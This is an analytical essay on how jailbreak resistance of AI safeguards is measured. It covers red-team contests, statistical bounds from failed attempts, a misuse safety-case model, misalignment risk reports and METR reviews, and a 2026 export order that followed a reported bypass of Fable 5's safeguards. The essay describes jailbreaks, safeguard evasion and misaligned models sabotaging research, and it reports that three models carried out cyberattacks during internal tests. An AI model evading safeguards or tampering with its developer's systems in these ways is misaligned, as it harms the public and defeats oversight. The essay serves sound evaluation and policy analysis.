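Anthropic's two results differ partly because the systems tested were different. The filters in the first contest blocked too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic loosened them before the public test. If a company cited the 3,000 hours from the first contest as evidence about its commercial product, it would be describing a stricter system than the one its customers use.

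A large total of hours can also be made up of small individual efforts. The 183 people in the first contest averaged about 16 hours each, or two working days. By RAND's measure of time, the contest was many separate OC1 attacks, so it shows little about what one skilled team could do in several months.

The rule for ending a test also affects what it can show. If a test ends at the first success, the developer can compare the time it took with how long an attacker would keep trying. If it ends after a fixed period without a success, the developer learns only that the time needed was probably longer than that period. The institute's figures are therefore easier to interpret than a contest that ended without a success, even though seven hours is little protection against someone prepared to spend weeks.

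Results also depend on how much the testers want to succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) recommends hiring contractors for their skill at evading safeguards and paying them a bonus for success. They should have at least the money, information and access that a real attacker would have, including any jailbreaks for sale on black markets. They should also own no shares in the developer, because shareholders would profit if the attack failed and the model went on sale. Alphabet's red team in the dispute over search data had the opposite incentive, because its employer gained from a successful attack.

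In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October, after its own comparison of the system with bounties run from April to September to test its biological weapons filters. Anthropic hopes that such methods will eventually keep it ahead of state attackers with large teams, which are far stronger than the attackers ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop.

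### What 300 failures show

Suppose that 300 people try to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that it is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely, so we can rule out any *p* for which the chance of such a run is below 5 per cent. The limit is where

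(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from just under 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the next 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

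A popular model may face far more attempts than that. If a developer expected 10,000 attempts and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance that any would succeed, it would need nearly 600,000 failures in a row to support the claim by this method, far more than any contest with human testers has produced.

Even the bound of 1 per cent is too optimistic for real attacks, because attempts are not independent and the success rate is not constant. Attackers learn from their failures, so someone's fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first. They also share what they find, and once one person posts a universal jailbreak, the success rate for everyone who reads it may jump from nearly zero to nearly one, at least until the developer fixes the flaw.

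Attackers also look for the weakest point, while a test often spreads its effort evenly. If the 300 failed attempts are spread evenly over 30 kinds of question, each kind has only ten, and the exact upper bound on the success rate for that kind is 26 per cent. An attacker needs to find only one kind of question on which the filters are weak. Automated testing can also miss weak points. A system can make a million failed attempts overnight, but if it never tries a certain approach, those failures provide no information about that approach.

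Some differences favour the defender. A real attacker risks a ban or a police investigation, and the developer can fix a flaw before many people have used it. But the formula accounts for none of this, so a developer that wants credit for bans and fast repairs needs a different argument.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues present a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and wants to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a fixed limit. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

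The developer first asks experts to write requests that such a person would make. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many each member has succeeded with after a given time. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead, based on how long a separate team needed to get round a ban.

The next step treats the safeguards as a delay. Without them, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time spent evading the safeguards. If *p*₀(*t*) is the attacker's chance of success after *t* days with the unprotected model, and *p*₁(*t*) is the chance with the protected one, then

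*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, and some attackers will give up first. The developer estimates how long attackers persist, averages the chance of success over those times, and multiplies it by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find the model's contribution, and compares that with the limit.

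As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt. Fifteen give up after 30 days and the other five after 100. The safeguards make everything take four times as long, so an attacker who stops after 100 days gets only as far as they would have in 25 days with an unprotected model.

| | Chance of success, 30 days | Chance of success, 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
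| No AI model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.065 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.105 |

The unprotected model adds about 0.74 successes a year and the protected model adds 0.04, or one success every 25 years. If the limit were 0.05 a year, the developer could release the protected model.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how long attackers persist. If ten of the 20 lasted for 100 days instead of five, the protected model would add 0.06 successes a year and exceed the limit, even though the red team's results would be the same. Red-teaming can measure how much work the safeguards create, but not how much a would-be mass murderer is willing to do, and there are too few past cases to estimate this. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement here, as they do for the number of attempts and the damage. They describe the calculation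 as a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". Cautious estimates would help, but the researchers acknowledge that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless costs for developers.

Clymer and colleagues deal better with shared jailbreaks. The red team keeps working after release and also searches the internet and black markets, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access if necessary. In their simulation, which used example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak became public, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A month would then be fast enough, but it would be too slow for a harm that needs only a few answers or a few days, and they do not resolve such cases. The margin would also shrink if better models let novices work faster.

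### "Low" risk from the model itself

Safety cases can also cover harm that no user intends. A developer may worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals the developer did not want, would sabotage the company's research or tamper with its systems. The model is then the attacker, and it may already have access to the company's code.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot cause the harm, and a control case is an argument that safeguards would prevent it. The distinction is also useful for misalignment, because an inability case no longer applies once the developer trains a more capable model.

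Anthropic has become less confident over the past year that its models pose little risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by its models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change partly to a June disclosure that three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

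Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines both kinds of argument. The company thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed. If they were misaligned in this way, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first two claims. The report gives no numbers for these likelihoods, so nobody can calculate whether the combined risk is "low".

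The research group METR has reviewed such claims with access to some unpublished material. Its first review this year covered a different risk, that models might cause a catastrophe by automating research, which Anthropic had rated "very low" in February. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise its public text.

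In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's reasoning is closer to an inability case than a control case, so its conclusion would not automatically extend to a more capable model.

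## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government applied the export-control standard of "unacceptable risk" to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The decision depended on how well one model's safeguards resisted attack. Both share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending computer systems.

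On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

### The letter and the worldwide shutdown

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would normally need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule.

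Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so people in countries that section does not target, such as Canada, also lost access.

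The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for that model.

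It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

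BIS had no ready-made rule to use instead because it had stopped enforcing the limit of 10^26 training operations for exporting weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Department had exceeded its powers. The Department withdrew the order a week later.

### What the government was worried about

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter (News Times, 2026). Most of what is known about the concern behind them comes from Anthropic or from press reports.

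Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown mention previously unknown flaws and working attack code. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a few minor flaws that were already known.

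Anthropic also tested other models on the same material. It reports that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker no capability beyond what available tools already provided. For example, Chinese military intelligence, one of the users the legal provision was meant to stop, could have used Kimi K2.7 instead.

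That answers the Amazon report well, but not every worry the report might raise. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them, so an official could reasonably see a minor bypass as a warning that someone would find a worse one. But Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over one narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer this way.

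### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new filter to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and says the filter blocks it "in over 99% of cases". The company also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic reports that CAISI judged the old safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. If so, they were already that strong on 12 June, which makes the order harder to understand. The government may have thought they were still not strong enough for this model, but it has not said so.

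Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt information about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common industry standard. The settlement also inconveniences users, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. "Now" implies that the risk had fallen. Lutnick gave no figure for the risk before or after, and Fox Business could not determine which changes had persuaded officials.

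### Testing the 99 per cent figure

The figure sounds reassuring because it describes a single try, whereas an attacker can try again. Suppose the filter stops each try with a probability of exactly 99 per cent, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it stops 100 tries in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

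Anthropic's figure is "over" 99 per cent, and the result depends heavily on how far over 99 it is. This table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Tries | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

As with the 300 failed jailbreaks, real attempts are not independent. The filter may always block one wording and always miss another, so repeating the blocked wording would be useless, but anyone who found the one it misses could keep using it.

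To turn the percentage into a limit on risk, Anthropic would first have to say how many tries an attacker gets. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and monitors it for attacks, so a persistent attacker might lose their account. If Anthropic banned accounts after five blocked tries, an attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of success with each account and would need 20 accounts to make 100 tries. Anthropic has not published such a rule or explained whether a "case" is a single request or a whole conversation, which affects what counts as a try.

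The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. An attacker who keeps getting blocked will probably try a different technique, and the 99 per cent figure doesn't apply to that. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. A more useful measure would be how long a red team with a stated budget needed to find a new variant that worked.

The most important missing quantity is the harm from each success. If 200 attackers made five tries each, a 1 per cent failure rate would produce about ten successes. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, in which case ten successes would do almost no damage. If Sacks is right about the "cyber weapon", a single success could do serious damage. The failure rate cannot settle that disagreement because it measures only how often the filter fails.

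Another reason the filter may have little effect on real risk is that blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

Anthropic seems to recognise that a success rate is not enough to judge a jailbreak. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Effort includes retries, so a bypass that works once in a hundred tries would score lower than one that works the first time. The scale would give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but it does not yet include a score at which a government should recall a model.

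### The missing standard

Using the seven parts of an attacker model, an outsider can reconstruct little of the judgement behind the June order.

| Part | What the government made public |
|---|---|
| Actor | Military intelligence in certain countries, though the order covered all foreign nationals |
| Resources | Nothing |
| Access | Any use of the models |
| Outside knowledge | Nothing |
| Success event | Diversion to a military-intelligence use, not further specified |
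| Acceptable probability | Below an "unacceptable risk" |
| Time horizon | "Until further notice" |

Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the order plausible, but calls it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies.

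Without a standard, outsiders also could not rule out a worse motive for the order. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court, so some people suspected the government of singling the company out, as Just Security notes. The suspicion is unproven, and Christakis acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. With a published test, outsiders could at least have checked whether GPT-5.5 would have failed it too.

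The best argument for the letter is that it let the government act quickly. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed Nvidia to sell the A800 in China, but it stopped access to Fable 5 three days after launch. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for a public consultation would have been unreasonable. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" from Amazon and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. Officials may also have had classified evidence, and publishing the details of a working bypass would have helped attackers.

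These arguments justify a fast order and some secrecy about the flaw, but not secrecy about the standard, which the government could have written before the emergency or published after it. Mayer Brown points out that BIS has a temporary category for newly controlled technology, where it could list the technical parameters that cause concern. A drawback of publishing a limit is that developers might build models to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips, but developers cannot deliberately comply with a limit they do not know.

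### The voluntary testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered officials to create a more orderly process. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The order says that nothing in its section on this process authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

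A voluntary process delayed OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company gave the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

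The think tank's Adam Conner concedes in that article that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps amount to one. Conner (2026) again described a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October. The view extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

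Kessler's testimony supports them. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that the industry had learned BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer does not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had watched a competitor lose its two best models two weeks earlier. For a company in that position, a request differs little from a licence requirement. An ordinary licensing system, however, would tell applicants what they had to prove and usually let them appeal.

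Officials completed the framework around the start of August and discussed it with the largest developers on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. The framework applies only to closed models, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Yicai.

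The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. Its *Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026) says the government now decides "which models may be released, when, and to whom". The White House's cyber office responded on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to the government's list, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, among other grounds, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage".

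Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a separate four-point plan in September built around independent audits and internal controls. Even after this agreement, the government appears not to have published its framework for covered models or the threshold by early December, so a developer outside the programme still cannot look up which test result would make its model covered.
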